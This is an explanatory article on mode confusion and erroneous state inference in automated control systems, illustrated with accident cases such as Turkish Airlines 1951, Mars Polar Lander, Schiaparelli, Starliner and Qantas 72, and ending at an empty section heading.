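# Mode confusion and erroneous state inference in automated control systems, and safeguards against them

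## What are mode confusion and erroneous state inference?

Mode confusion and erroneous state inference are two kinds of error that arise when people and computers share control of a machine. In mode confusion, the operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in or what it will do in that mode. In erroneous state inference, the automation computes a false state for the machine it controls, such as "on the ground" for an aircraft that is still flying, and acts on it. Most of the evidence on both comes from aviation, though they also occur in spacecraft, cars, ships and medical devices. Either error can pass without harm, but some of the worst accidents happened when both occurred together.

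### The control loop

An automatic controller works in a loop. Sensors take measurements of the machine, and the controller uses them to compute a state estimate, which might include the machine's altitude, its speed, and whether its wheels are on the ground. A decision rule turns the estimate into a command, and actuators (motors, valves, hydraulic jacks) carry it out. The sensors then measure the machine's response, and the loop repeats. For most of a flight, an airliner's autothrottle, the system that sets engine thrust, uses this loop to control airspeed. It compares the measured speed with the speed the pilots selected and moves the thrust levers to reduce the difference.

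A person supervising an automated system chooses targets, switches functions on and off, watches the displays and takes over if something goes wrong. This job is different from working the machine by hand, and in some ways harder. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that operators' errors have changed with the job and now come from confusion about the current state of the system rather than random slips.

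The state estimate is always an inference, because sensors measure proxies. For example, the radio altimeter that airliners use near the ground sends a radio signal downward and times the echo. If the echo takes $t$ seconds and $c$ is the speed of light, the height is $h = ct/2$, less a fixed correction that makes the reading zero when the main wheels touch the runway. Without the correction, the echo takes about 4 microseconds at 2,000 feet and about 55 nanoseconds at 27 feet. This calculation is valid only if the echo came from the ground. If the signal leaked straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one, the formula would still produce a height, and it could look like a valid reading.

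Measurements also arrive at intervals and contain noise, and each reading is slightly out of date by the time the controller uses it. An aircraft on approach at 144 knots, for example, travels about 74 metres every second. Averaging several readings reduces the noise but makes the result older. A diagram in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* places measurement inaccuracies and feedback delays on the sensing side of the control loop, next to sensors that work badly or give no reading.

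### Modes, and being wrong about them

A mode is a state of the automation in which it follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Caps lock on a keyboard is a familiar example. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes an airliner autopilot with several modes for vertical flight. In one it climbs at a rate the pilot sets, in another it climbs at whatever rate maintains a chosen airspeed, and in another it holds its altitude. Pilots select many modes by pressing a button. Indirect mode changes happen without a direct command, when a sensor reading crosses a limit or another system triggers them. The flight mode annunciator, a strip on each pilot's display, shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning ready to take over when their conditions are met.

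Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator assumes but is wrong in the actual one, like typing a password with caps lock on. A pilot who touches nothing can be confused for minutes without committing a mode error. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect, whatever the cause. Mode confusion is a common cause, but a broken actuator can surprise an operator who knows the correct mode.

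Rushby and colleagues class mode confusion as one type of automation surprise. This classification fits the cases that come to light, but it leaves out the time that can pass between the false belief and the unexpected event. In the accident described below, more than a minute passed, and the aircraft could easily have been saved during that time.

### The process model

The concept of a process model, from the MIT system safety researcher Leveson, covers both mode confusion and erroneous state inference. In her theory, every controller, human or automatic, chooses its actions using a model of the current state of whatever it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. In software the process model may be a few variables, and in people it is usually called a mental model. Erroneous state inference is then a mismatch between the automation's process model and the world, and mode confusion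 is a mismatch between the operator's process model and the automation.

The operator's model must be larger than the automation's, because it has to include both the aircraft and the automation flying it. To predict what an autothrottle will do next, a pilot may need to know what height it is using, which may differ from the height on the pilot's own display. Erroneous state inference leads to mode confusion when a false estimate triggers an indirect mode change. The operator can see that the aircraft is nowhere near the condition that normally triggers that mode, and so has no reason to expect it.

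### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of runway 18R at Amsterdam Schiphol. The crash killed nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots, and injured 120. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The first officer, new to the airline and on a seventeenth training flight with passengers, was flying from the right-hand seat. The captain was also the instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them as a safety observer.

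The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The left one had given false readings since shortly after take-off, and on the approach it read -8 feet. That height is impossible, because valid readings run from -2 to -6 feet even with all wheels on the ground. But it was within the range the system was designed to handle. Each reading carries a label indicating whether other systems should use it, and the altimeter's computer labelled the false height "normal". The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the reading had been labelled "failed". The investigators never found a single cause for the bad readings. The manufacturer of the altimeter computers suggested that the signal had leaked directly between the antennas. That would fit a reading just below zero, because such a short path is smaller than the fixed correction.

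Just before touchdown a landing aircraft raises its nose and cuts its thrust, a manoeuvre called the flare. The 737's autothrottle has a mode for this, "retard flare", which pulls the thrust levers back to idle. The mode starts when four conditions hold:

- the radio height is below 27 feet;
- the flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees;
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed;
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to capture one.

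At 2,000 feet, the false reading had already met the height condition, and the flaps and autothrottle mode met the next two. The crew met the last condition when they set the autopilot to descend from 2,000 feet.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lines up with the runway 5.5 nautical miles out, above the normal glide path |
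| by 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew select a descent; retard flare starts and the thrust levers go to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft meets the glide path from above |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew select landing flaps, then a target speed of 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | Speed falls through the target and keeps falling |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The stick shaker, which warns of an approaching stall, starts |
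| 10:25:50 | – | – | A pilot disconnects the autothrottle, with the levers at idle |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 | – | A pilot pushes the levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | – | The flight data recorder stops |

Meanwhile the right-hand autopilot, with a correct height from the right-hand altimeter, kept following the glide path. With no thrust, it could do so only by raising the nose. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so slowing from 144 to 107 knots would have cut lift by a factor of about 1.8 if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had stayed the same. Carrying the same weight therefore required a larger angle. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. This aircraft stalled at roughly 20 degrees, between 400 and 450 feet up. Boeing's test flights showed that recovering from a full stall takes 500 to 800 feet of height.

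No software malfunctioned here. In the Dutch Safety Board's tests, this type of autothrottle responded to a height labelled "normal" as its designers intended. Its command fits the MIT slides' category of a potentially safe command given too early.

#### What the crew believed

The crew knew that something was wrong with an altimeter. False landing-gear warnings had sounded several times on the way down, the captain had said "radio altimeter", and the safety pilot mentioned the failure again about 70 seconds before the stick shaker. But they could not know that the fault mattered. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Board, found that Boeing's manuals and training implied that a crew flying on the right-hand autopilot was protected from a fault on the left. Nothing in them revealed that the autothrottle still used the left-hand altimeter.

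The aircraft's behavior also matched what the crew wanted. Air traffic control had kept it at 2,000 feet until it was above the glide path, so the crew needed to descend and slow down at the same time, which takes idle thrust. The annunciator read "RETARD". According to Dekker, the 737 has two modes that appear under that word, one for descent and one for the flare, and both bring the thrust levers to idle. The descent mode normally gives way to one in which the autothrottle protects against low speed and the pilots can push the levers forward again. The flare mode does not maintain a speed, and it pulls the levers back if a pilot advances them and lets go. The expected display after the crew's selection was "MCP SPD", for a speed set on the control panel, but nobody remarked on the difference.

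According to the Dutch Safety Board, for about the first 75 seconds the aircraft's behavior was consistent with what the crew believed. After that, they had to notice that the thrust had not come back up, but all three pilots were busy with a late landing checklist. When the captain called out 500 feet, the airspeed on the other side of the same display was about 19 knots below target.

Within a second of the stick shaker activating, someone, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. In the usual mode for that phase of flight, they would have stayed there. The captain called "I have" to take control, the first officer most likely let go, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle in about a second. This mode error explains only part of the delay, because after a pilot disconnected the autothrottle, the levers stayed at idle for another six seconds,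 though nothing was holding them there. The captain had probably last practised recovery from a near-stall about thirteen years earlier, since the rules did not require refresher training in it. In simulator tests, applying full thrust immediately after the warning saved the aircraft.

#### How much to blame on the crew

The Dutch Safety Board and Dekker agree on nearly all the facts but draw different conclusions. The Board holds that the crew failed to monitor their speed, and that the airline's rules required the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because the checklist was incomplete and the thrust was still at idle. Dekker emphasizes design and training, and objects that Boeing's advice after the accident, to watch the instruments more carefully, still left it possible for one failed sensor to bring down an aircraft.

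The earlier history supports Dekker on this point. In 2004 Boeing reviewed two flights on which retard flare had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet after negative altimeter readings. It concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. The mode had also started wrongly on two of the nine earlier flights still on the accident aircraft's recorder, and neither crew logged it. Pilots usually caught the fault, but if a design relies on them to catch it every time, sooner or later the fault will occur when the crew are busy and on an approach where it looks like normal operation. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which involved a flight-control function called MCAS, also combined one bad sensor with a crew who had not been told what depended on it.

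### When an estimate meets a command

For about a second at 460 feet, the autothrottle overrode a pilot's demand for thrust because it was using a computed height of -8 feet. The pilots could have overcome it by holding the levers forward by hand, disconnecting the autothrottle or pressing the go-around button, but only if they knew it was countering their input. Engineers use the term "authority" for how far, how fast and how often a controller may move the controls, and whether the operator can overcome it.

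Taking all such authority away from automation would be a poor remedy. Pilots sometimes fly sound aircraft into stalls, and many airliners have envelope protection, functions that resist or block commands leading outside a safe range of speed, attitude or angle of attack. These functions save lives when the computer's estimate of the aircraft's state is right. A computer can compare sensors before it acts, and from 2006 new 737s had software that allowed retard flare only if the two altimeters agreed within 20 feet. That software was incompatible with the older autothrottle on this aircraft, and the Board's tests showed that it could not always prevent the unwanted mode. Comparison also fails when a single cause, such as ice, corrupts several sensors together, which is called a common-cause failure. A computer can also switch to a simpler mode with fewer functions and protections when its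 data look unreliable, but the operator must then keep track of another mode. This switch is called a reversion. Designers of any such safeguard must decide how good the evidence for an inferred state must be before it can outweigh a human command, and who flies the aircraft while the evidence is in doubt.

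## How does a controller come to a false estimate of the system's state?

The false estimate on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 began with a bad sensor reading. A controller can also reach a false estimate when its sensors are working, if its software draws a wrong conclusion from the readings, such as "landed" or "below ground". Three of the cases below involve uncrewed spacecraft, which are easier to interpret than airliner accidents because no crew could catch the error or add one of their own.

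### A signal with a second cause

Mars Polar Lander was a NASA probe due to land near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999. As planned, it stopped transmitting before entering the atmosphere, but nobody heard from it again. The fullest account is *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission.

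The lander was to descend on a parachute and then on rocket engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they could overturn the lander. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg met the ground. The software stopped the engines as soon as one leg signalled contact, because waiting for a second would have been risky if the lander came down tilted.

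But the ground was not the only thing that could trip these sensors. The legs swung out from their stowed position at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt usually produced a false signal lasting some thousandths of a second. The software was already reading each sensor 100 times a second by then. It treated each leg as follows:

1. If two readings in a row showed contact, the software stored "touchdown" for that leg. No later reading could clear the stored value.
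2. When the radar measured a height of 40 metres, the software checked the sensors. If a sensor's last two readings showed contact at that moment, it had to be faulty, since the lander was still in the air, and the software ignored it from then on.
3. The software then enabled engine shutdown. From the next reading onward, a stored "touchdown" from any leg with a healthy sensor would stop the engines.

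For a leg whose sensor tripped during deployment, the sequence ran like this:

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored value | Sensor health | Shutdown enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs deploy | No contact | No touchdown | Good | No |
| Legs deploy, about 1,500 metres | Contact, twice in a row | Touchdown | Good | No |
| Jolt dies away | No contact | Touchdown | Good | No |
| Radar measures 40 metres | No contact | Touchdown | Good | Yes |
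| Next reading | No contact | Touchdown | Good | Yes; engines stop |

The health check used the sensor's current reading, while the shutdown decision used the stored one. Engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck permanently on, and it correctly marked that sensor as bad and waited for the other legs. But if a healthy sensor gave a brief false signal that ended before the health check, the stored reading could still trigger a shutdown and destroy the spacecraft.

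At 40 metres the lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second. Mars's gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so without thrust the speed at the surface would be

$$v = \sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 22 \text{ metres per second},$$

about nine times the planned 2.4.

A jolt counted as a touchdown if its signal covered two consecutive readings, which were 10 milliseconds apart. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never do this, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For durations in between, it depended on when the signal began. If the signal is equally likely to begin at any point between two readings, one lasting $d$ milliseconds covers two readings with probability $(d-10)/10$, which is 60% for a 16-millisecond signal. In the deployment tests that JPL reports, mean durations ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. The most realistic tests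 used a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The first deployment gave signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds on the three legs, and one of them would have stopped the engines. The second gave signals of 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds, and two would have.

No flight data confirm that the engines shut down early, because the lander sent no telemetry during the descent. The board also listed six other failures that it could not exclude, among them loss of control and a landing site too rough to survive. The case for an early shutdown rests on the tests and the code, but it is strong. If the lander was working properly when it reached 40 metres, the software would almost certainly have stopped its engines there.

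Accounts differ on when the legs deployed. Thomas puts it at 40 metres in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, a set of MIT teaching slides, but in the board's timeline deployment was complete about a minute before the lander reached that height. The difference matters for the diagnosis because by 40 metres the sensors were reading correctly again and the false estimate remained only in the computer's memory. Ignoring the sensors until then would therefore have prevented the accident.

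The system requirements called for the software to start sampling data before the lander entered the atmosphere, but not to use the data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the engineers later changed to 40. Early sampling was meant to keep the processor load steady, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on previous missions. The software specification included the instruction to sample early but omitted the restriction on using the data. As a result, early sampling exposed the software to a signal that would have been over before the data were needed.

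Engineers also missed several later chances to find the fault. A test of the leg on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later the team reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the computer. They corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the footpads, but did not repeat the deployment. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but had no concerns after the contractor described the software.

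After the loss, a test on the 2001 lander exposed the fault by accident. An engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines shut down prematurely. The repair was a single line of code that resets the stored value to "no touchdown" at every reading.

### A sensor outside its range

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, it transmitted data during its descent, so investigators could reconstruct the error in detail. ESA's inspector general chaired the inquiry and published a shortened version of its findings in *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

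No sensor measured directly which way the lander was pointing as it descended. A sun sensor supplied the starting attitude, or orientation, before entry. After that the computer added up the rotation rates from the gyroscopes in an inertial measurement unit. For rotation about one axis, the sum is

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + \int_0^t \omega \, dt,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting angle and $\omega$ the measured rate. A weakness of this method is that an error in $\omega$ does not disappear when the measurements become good again. It stays in the total.

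The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and set the lander swinging roughly 2.5 times a second. For a moment, the lander rotated faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor set a flag marking the reading as saturated, meaning stuck at the top of its range. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's attitude as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted far longer. By the time it cleared, the computed attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the lander almost upside down in the software's calculations.

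The duration mattered so much because the error grew with time. For example, at a constant 150 degrees per second, a rate that simulations before the flight had shown to be possible, the error reaches about 2 degrees after 15 milliseconds and 165 degrees after 1.1 seconds.

The false attitude did no harm for almost a minute. The swinging died down, the lander descended at its normal speed, and a timer released the front heat shield on schedule. Then the radar came on. It measured distances along its beams, and to get a height the software had to multiply the distance by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the vertical:

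$$h = r\cos\theta.$$

The cosine of an angle over 90 degrees is negative. At 165 degrees it is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres would become a height of roughly −3.6 kilometres. The software had no rule for rejecting a height below ground.

The program had a check that compared the radar with the inertial unit, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The program then used the radar data anyway, because its designers had reasoned that a landing was impossible without them. They had prepared for a faulty radar but assumed that the computed attitude was perfect, so the program never treated the attitude as a possible source of the error. Yet the radar was working, and its echoes showed that its antennas faced the ground.

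With a height below the limit for that phase, the software released the parachute and the rear shell. The thrusters started two seconds later. They were to switch off once the lander's energy, potential plus kinetic, fell below a set value. Per kilogram that energy is

$$\frac{E}{m} = gh + \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

A height of −3.6 kilometres makes the first term so negative that the lander would have needed a speed of about 160 metres per second to bring the total back to zero. The condition was met at once, and the thrusters stopped after three seconds, as soon as their control logic allowed. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they were supposed to fire for 30 seconds, and the computer also switched on the systems meant for use on the surface. Schiaparelli, still about 3.7 kilometres up, fell for another 34 seconds and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

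Both landers kept a false value after the sensor had recovered, one in a stored flag and the other in a running sum. Schiaparelli's original disturbance was also foreseeable. When NASA ran its own, more detailed parachute simulations for the inquiry, the rotation rate exceeded the inertial unit's range in a substantial number of them. The European model left out how a parachute's open area pulsates at supersonic speed, and the inquiry found that this pulsation alone could explain the fast rotation. Nobody expected such rates, so nobody analyzed saturation as a danger. After the unit was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved in saturation either. The test bench used the unit only for electrical and polarity checks, so it could not show how the software would handle a saturated reading.

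### The wrong point in the schedule

A controller that follows a schedule must estimate how far through it the system is, often using a clock. Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital test flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. The Atlas V rocket released it on a path that fell just short of orbit. According to The Space Review's *The year of commercial crew comes to an end, without crew*, the capsule was supposed to fire its own engines about 15 minutes later to reach orbit.

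The timing of that burn depended on a mission clock, which the capsule set by reading the time from the rocket before launch. It should have done this during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket fixes the time of lift-off. NASA attributes the failure to a coding error that made the capsule read the time before the terminal count began. The clock then ran correctly from the wrong starting time and, according to SpaceNews, was off by 11 hours.

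Officials gave two accounts of what the software computed from this. On the day of the launch, SpaceNews quoted NASA's administrator as saying that the capsule had behaved as if it were in the middle of the burn. Two months later, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that the software had skipped the burn because it treated it as completed many hours earlier, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*. The later account fits the timing better. The burn was due about half an hour after lift-off and, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Starliner Lands After Abbreviated Flight Test*, should have lasted 40 seconds, so a clock 11 hours off could hardly have put the capsule in the middle of it.

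Starliner kept firing small thrusters to hold its attitude instead of firing its engines to reach orbit, and this used a lot of propellant. Controllers on the ground had trouble getting commands through. They eventually put the capsule in a stable orbit, but it no longer had enough propellant to approach the station, and it landed safely after two days. The ground team could rescue it because the false estimate had left the spacecraft intact and given them time to respond. Neither Mars lander had that time, and radio signals from Mars take minutes to arrive in any case.

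Boeing and the rocket's manufacturer had tested their systems together, but only up to the moment of separation. Mulholland said that running the simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the missed burn. A single run from launch to docking took more than 25 hours, so the team had divided the flight into parts and tested each one separately. That is a reasonable way to test functions that stay within one part, but the clock was set in one part and its value first mattered in the next.

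Boeing then searched the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit and found a second false assumption, about the shape of the vehicle. Before re-entry, the capsule sheds its service module, which carries most of the engines. The module's propulsion controller needs a map of its thrusters and valves, and the correct map changes when the two sections separate. The controller had only the map for the joined spacecraft. Using it after separation could have driven the module back into the capsule and damaged the capsule's heat shield. Engineers sent up a correction about three hours before landing. Ground tests had missed the problem because the real controller was being used in an engine test, and the simulated controller that replaced it also lacked the correct map.

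### In the air or on the ground

Like Mars Polar Lander, an airliner must detect touchdown every time it lands, because some of the equipment that stops it on the runway could make it crash if used in flight. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and reverse thrust directs engine power forward. Aircraft computers therefore lock such functions until the sensors indicate a landing. The rules for deciding this, called air/ground logic, commonly use landing-gear compression and wheel speed as proxies for being on the ground.

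On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Expecting wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, the crew had added speed and kept the aircraft banked into a crosswind. But the wind had shifted behind them, and the aircraft touched down fast, well along the runway, and on its right wheels only. On this A320, the ground spoilers required either weight on both main legs or wheels turning at 72 knots or more, and reverse thrust required weight on both legs. The left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right, and until then the wheels slid on the flooded surface without spinning up. For those nine seconds, the computers treated the aircraft as airborne while it used up about 750 metres of runway, and the pilots could not override the lock on the spoilers and reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end and struck an embankment, and two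 of the 70 people on board died.

The Polish commission that investigated the accident listed the crew's decisions first among the causes and the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. That order is defensible, since a slower approach or a second attempt would have avoided the problem. But the logic kept the brakes off in the conditions where the crew most needed them. A wet runway lengthens the stopping distance and keeps the wheels from spinning up, and a gusty crosswind is a good reason to land on one leg first.

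Mars Polar Lander needed only one leg out of three to conclude that it had landed, while the A320 needed both. Each rule guards against one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose that each leg's sensor falsely indicates ground with probability $p$ and misses a real touchdown with probability $q$, independently of the other legs. The errors then come out as follows:

| Rule | False "on the ground" | Missed touchdown |
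|---|---|---|
| Any one of three legs | $1-(1-p)^3$, about $3p$ if $p$ is small | $q^3$ |
| Both of two legs | $p^2$ | $1-(1-q)^2$, about $2q$ if $q$ is small |

Neither rule is better in general. The lander's designers feared that the engines would keep running after touchdown, while airliner designers fear that spoilers will open in flight. The calculation also makes both rules look better than they are, because the legs are not independent. All three of the lander's legs deployed at about the same time, and at Warsaw a single wet runway kept the wheels on both sides from spinning fast enough to indicate touchdown. Voting among sensors has the same problem.

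On 17 January 2019, both engines of a Boeing 787 belonging to the Japanese airline ANA shut down just after it landed at Osaka's Itami airport. The suspected cause is a protection that cuts the fuel to an engine producing far more thrust than the pilots have commanded, and that is meant to act only on the ground. If that is right, the air/ground logic correctly determined that the aircraft was on the ground, which allowed the protection to act on a false estimate of the engines' state. But this is a suspicion, not the finding of an official investigation, so the case is weaker evidence than the others.

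### What the specifications left out

Thomas teaches that accidents can happen without any component failing, using both Mars landers as examples in which every part did what its designers intended. This is nearly true of Schiaparelli. Specialists who examined its flight software for the inquiry concluded that it performed as expected. It even reproduced a mistake in its specification, which gave the wrong sign for the direction of rotation during saturation. Tests after the crash showed that the sign made no difference, since a large error in either direction would have been fatal. The inertial unit was not broken either. The engineers underestimated how long its flag would last because nobody had recorded or measured the duration when they accepted the unit.

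Mars Polar Lander fits this pattern less well. Its code met the software specification but violated the system requirement from which engineers had derived it, so whether it "worked as specified" depends on the document used. JPL's board judged that the software "was not properly implemented". Starliner's clock is a clear exception, because NASA classes it as a coding error. The missing thruster map is closer to the pattern. Mulholland told SpaceNews that the requirement for a second map was never included in the documents defining the controller's connections to the rest of the spacecraft. At Warsaw the logic worked as designed, but the design did not allow for a fast landing on one leg and a flooded runway.

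The software in such accidents does not always do what it should. Most of these cases involve a situation that the programmers' specification did not cover. Sometimes nobody had thought of it, and sometimes, as with the lander's legs, one group of engineers had seen it in a test and another group wrote the code without knowing. Checking code against its specification is a poor way to find such an omission, because the tests come from the same document. JPL notes that the lander's unit tests verified the written requirements, which did not include the one that mattered.

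The gap can also go unnoticed when a mission succeeds. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if Schiaparelli's saturation flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have learned about the unrealistic parachute model or the missing checks on attitude and height. ESA was planning to land a much larger spacecraft on Mars four years later.

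## Why can redundant sensors still mislead a controller?

The autothrottle on Turkish Airlines 1951 took its height from one altimeter, and MCAS on the 737 MAX later acted on one angle-of-attack sensor. For critical measurements, many aircraft instead carry three sensors and a computer that compares them. Two sensors that disagree don't show which is wrong, but a third reading usually identifies the faulty one. This protects well against a single broken sensor but much less well when two fail in the same way, and small details of how the computer compares the readings can defeat it even when only one has failed.

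### Combining three readings

A computer can use the median of three readings, meaning the middle value. It can also exclude the reading that differs most from the others and average the remaining two, or simply average all three. Suppose that an aircraft's true angle of attack is 2 degrees:

| Readings (degrees) | Median | Odd one excluded, rest averaged | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
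| 2.0, 2.1, 50.0 (one sensor wrong) | 2.1 | 2.05 | 18.0 |
| 2.0, 4.2, 4.6 (two sensors wrong) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

With a plain average, one bad sensor can shift the result by any amount. The median limits the damage, because a single wrong reading has the same effect whether it is wrong by 5 degrees or 50. Excluding the bad sensor also works, but the designer must choose how far a reading may stray, and for how long, before the computer rejects it. Tight limits can exclude a healthy sensor after a brief disturbance, while loose ones let a faulty sensor affect the result for longer. Rejection also reduces redundancy, since the two remaining sensors cannot form a majority if they disagree.

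Taking the median and excluding the outlier both assume that at most one sensor is wrong at a time, or that two wrong sensors err in opposite directions. When two of three sensors agree on a false value, excluding the outlier discards the only correct reading.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

If each of three sensors fails during a flight with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least two fail is

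$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

For $p = 0.0001$ this is about 3 in 100 million, which makes three sensors about 3,300 times safer than one. That figure overstates the danger, because two independent failures may push the readings in opposite directions and leave the correct value in the middle.

Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that also affects a second sensor in the same way. The probability of such a common-cause failure is about

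$$0.05 \times 0.0001 = 0.000005,$$

or 5 in a million. This is about 170 times the independent term, so it determines almost the whole risk. Three sensors are now only about 20 times safer than one. More reliable sensors would help less than one might expect, because making $p$ ten times smaller cuts the independent term by a factor of 100 but the shared term by only 10. The 5% is an assumption for illustration. The real share is hard to measure, since common-cause failures are rare and often come from something that nobody had thought to count.

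Maintenance errors can disable several redundant sensors at once. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, during a check flight. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze three days later, shortly after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, and both sensors stopped moving. French investigators attributed the accident to the crew's improvised test procedures and their failure, under the resulting workload, to notice the jammed sensors.

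### Qantas 72: one faulty unit

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. Three air data units, each with its own sensors, supplied the flight-control computers with airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, among its correct ones. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), found that the unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, and that it did not mark the false angles of attack as invalid. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew heard stall and overspeed warnings, though the aircraft was close to neither condition, and two minutes later the nose dropped.

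#### How the spikes got through

For most quantities, the A330's computers used the median sensor reading. Angle of attack was an exception because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. In a sideslip, when the air meets the aircraft partly from one side, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong by a similar amount. On a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct left-hand sensor.

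Airbus therefore changed the algorithm before either type entered service. The new version used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept sensor 3 for comparison. It checked the values 25 times a second and worked as follows:

1. If a sensor differed from the median by more than a set amount for longer than one second, the computer rejected its air data unit for the rest of the flight.
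2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed from the median by more than a set amount, even briefly, the computer stopped using current readings. For 1.2 seconds it used the last good angle instead.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 for one sample. It did not compare this value with the median or limit how far it could jump.
4. The computer then went back to using the average, with a limit on how fast the result could change.

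Airbus chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could fly on an old angle while manoeuvring, so the computer had to take a new one at that point. By then it would have rejected any sensor with a lasting fault, and a single spike would normally have ended. But if one spike ended within a second and another was present at the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer accepted the second spike as valid. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with this sequence:

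| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 (degrees) | Sensor 2 (degrees) | Angle used (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | about 2.3 | about 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | A spike shorter than 1 second | 2.3 | 2.3, from memory |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | 50.6 | 2.3 | 26 |
| After that | Normal again | 2.3 | Falls gradually from 26 |

The other two units worked normally for the whole flight, so the median would have stayed near 2.3 degrees. The algorithm had enough good sensors but failed to use them. Airbus had introduced this flaw while trying to stop two wrong sensors from outvoting a correct one.

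#### The effect on the aircraft

At 26 degrees the aircraft would have been deep in a stall, so two functions pushed the nose down. High angle-of-attack protection, a form of envelope protection, moved the elevators by 4 degrees. A function that corrects a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6 degrees. The combined command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect. A somewhat larger spike would have done less harm, because the computers switched off the angle-of-attack protection if the angle they were using exceeded 30 degrees. With sensor 2 at 2.3 degrees, this would have taken a spike of about 58 degrees.

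The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb. The recorded vertical acceleration, normally 1 g, reached −0.80 g near the centre of the aircraft and probably exceeded −1.2 g at the rear. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

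The A330 also had three primary flight-control computers, each with a second channel that checked the first. The two channels read the spikes at slightly different moments, so their results briefly disagreed and another computer took over. But that computer used the same algorithm and data. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, it commanded a second, milder one, in which the aircraft lost 400 feet.

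#### Why nobody had found the flaw

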